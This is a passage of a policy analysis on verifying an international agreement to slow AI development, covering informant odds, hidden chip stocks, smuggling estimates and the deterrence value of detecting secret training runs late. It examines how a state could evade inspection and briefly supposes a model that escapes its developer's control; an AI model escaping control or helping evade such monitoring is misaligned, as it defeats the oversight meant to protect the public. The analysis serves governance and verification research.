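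The argument about informants depends on how many people know about the project. Suppose each of them has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it that year is 90 percent with 100 people, 37 percent with 1,000, and less than 1 percent with 5,000. A smaller run needs fewer sites and fewer people, so informants are least likely to expose the smallest violations. Governments also choose the staff of secret programmes carefully and tell them as little as possible, which would make reports rarer than in an ordinary company.

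AI 2040 Plan A, a scenario about an international agreement to slow AI development, assumes that one country hides chips. The secret project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, or 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million at the start of 2029. About half of the world total is used for AI research, so open research has about 200 times as much computing power as the secret project. The scenario predicts that the secret project will progress very slowly, provided that few of the improvements made elsewhere leak to it. It expresses high confidence that no secret project exists by 2040, because inspectors by then have reliable lie detectors and ways to monitor chips without learning trade secrets. Even without these, it considers a project of that size very likely to be discovered, though with less confidence.

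The project would be slow only compared with the rest of the world. At the speed Meta's chips sustained, 500,000 H100s could complete a run as large as Grok 4's in about a month. The project's small share of the world's chips would therefore do little to protect an agreement meant to prevent models somewhat beyond those of 2026. To rule out a project of this size from chip records alone, states would have to account for more than 99.75 percent of the world's computing power.

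Present records fall well short of that. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a newsletter article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. That is enough power for about a million H100s by Teague and colleagues' figures for servers and networks, or twice the hidden stock in Plan A. These chips presumably have many owners, and export controls are weaker than a treaty that both sides had agreed to enforce. But outsiders could still estimate the total, which suggests that smuggling on this scale leaves evidence even when nobody can say where each chip went.

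Cankaya worries more about secret work on chips that inspectors already know about. A developer could honestly declare a data centre and its total computation, and still use part of it for forbidden research, so Cankaya wants a record of every piece of work the chips do, not just a FLOP total. But these records wouldn't reveal an undeclared building, and Cankaya leaves chip tracking to others. Inspectors would need both the records and chip tracking, because the better they monitored declared chips, the more a cheating state would depend on hidden ones.

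### What late discovery is worth

A state that tests a nuclear device learns whether the design works but destroys the device. It must build more weapons before it can use them, so an accusation weeks later can still affect what it does next. A training run leaves the developer with a finished model, which it can copy within minutes and start running the same day on the chips that trained it. Daley points out that late detection therefore gives no warning.

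The usual reply is that a developer who expects to be caught, even late, may decide not to cheat. A simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. Let G be the developer's gain from the model, C the penalty, and p the chance that inspectors catch the run. If they always catch it in time to stop it, the developer gets the gain only when it escapes detection, and cheating doesn't pay if

p × C > (1 − p) × G.

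If they catch it only after the developer has had the full benefit, cheating doesn't pay if

p × C > G.

Cankaya uses the second rule, from work by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. With a 90 percent chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 11 percent of the gain if detection comes early and 111 percent if it comes late. Late detection can still deter, but at this detection rate the penalty must be ten times as large.

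The penalty also has to be credible. The official who accused DeepSeek would not say whether the allegation would affect the company's chances of buying H200s, a less advanced chip that Washington had agreed to let Chinese firms buy. Technical evidence appeared almost nine months later, and it still didn't show that anyone had broken the law. Meanwhile, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group released models with the same Blackwell patterns. This is only weak evidence that the accusation failed to deter them, because they may have begun training earlier or rented the chips lawfully. But a state considering a secret run could reasonably expect a long argument before it faced any punishment. Its accusers would also have reason to be cautious. Cankaya cites the mistaken American claims about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous signs.

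The value of detecting a finished run depends on how quickly the developer benefits from the model. If the model is valuable mainly for the research it can do or the money it can earn over several years, inspectors who find it after three months can still deny the developer most of the gain by getting the chips shut down. If the model lets its owner carry out a decisive cyberattack within days, or escapes the developer's control, finding it after three months is too late to prevent the harm. A developer that expects the model to give it a lasting military advantage might not fear punishment at all, since the states that would punish it would be weaker by then.

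The developer's risk of exposure also grows over time, because much of the evidence doesn't expire. If a secret has a 10 percent chance of coming out each year, the chance that it has come out is 19 percent after two years and 65 percent after ten. A company that plans to operate for decades might take that long-term risk seriously, but a government that believes the next two years will decide the outcome probably wouldn't.

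Discovering a finished run is most useful as a warning when the developer plans more runs. If inspectors find a run a month after it ended, they can't undo that model, but they may be able to prevent a larger successor. Developers plan the infrastructure for a run months ahead, so there would be some time to demand an inspection or cut off the supply of chips. There would be less time if the developer already had enough chips for the next run, or if the first model was good enough at AI research to help prepare it.
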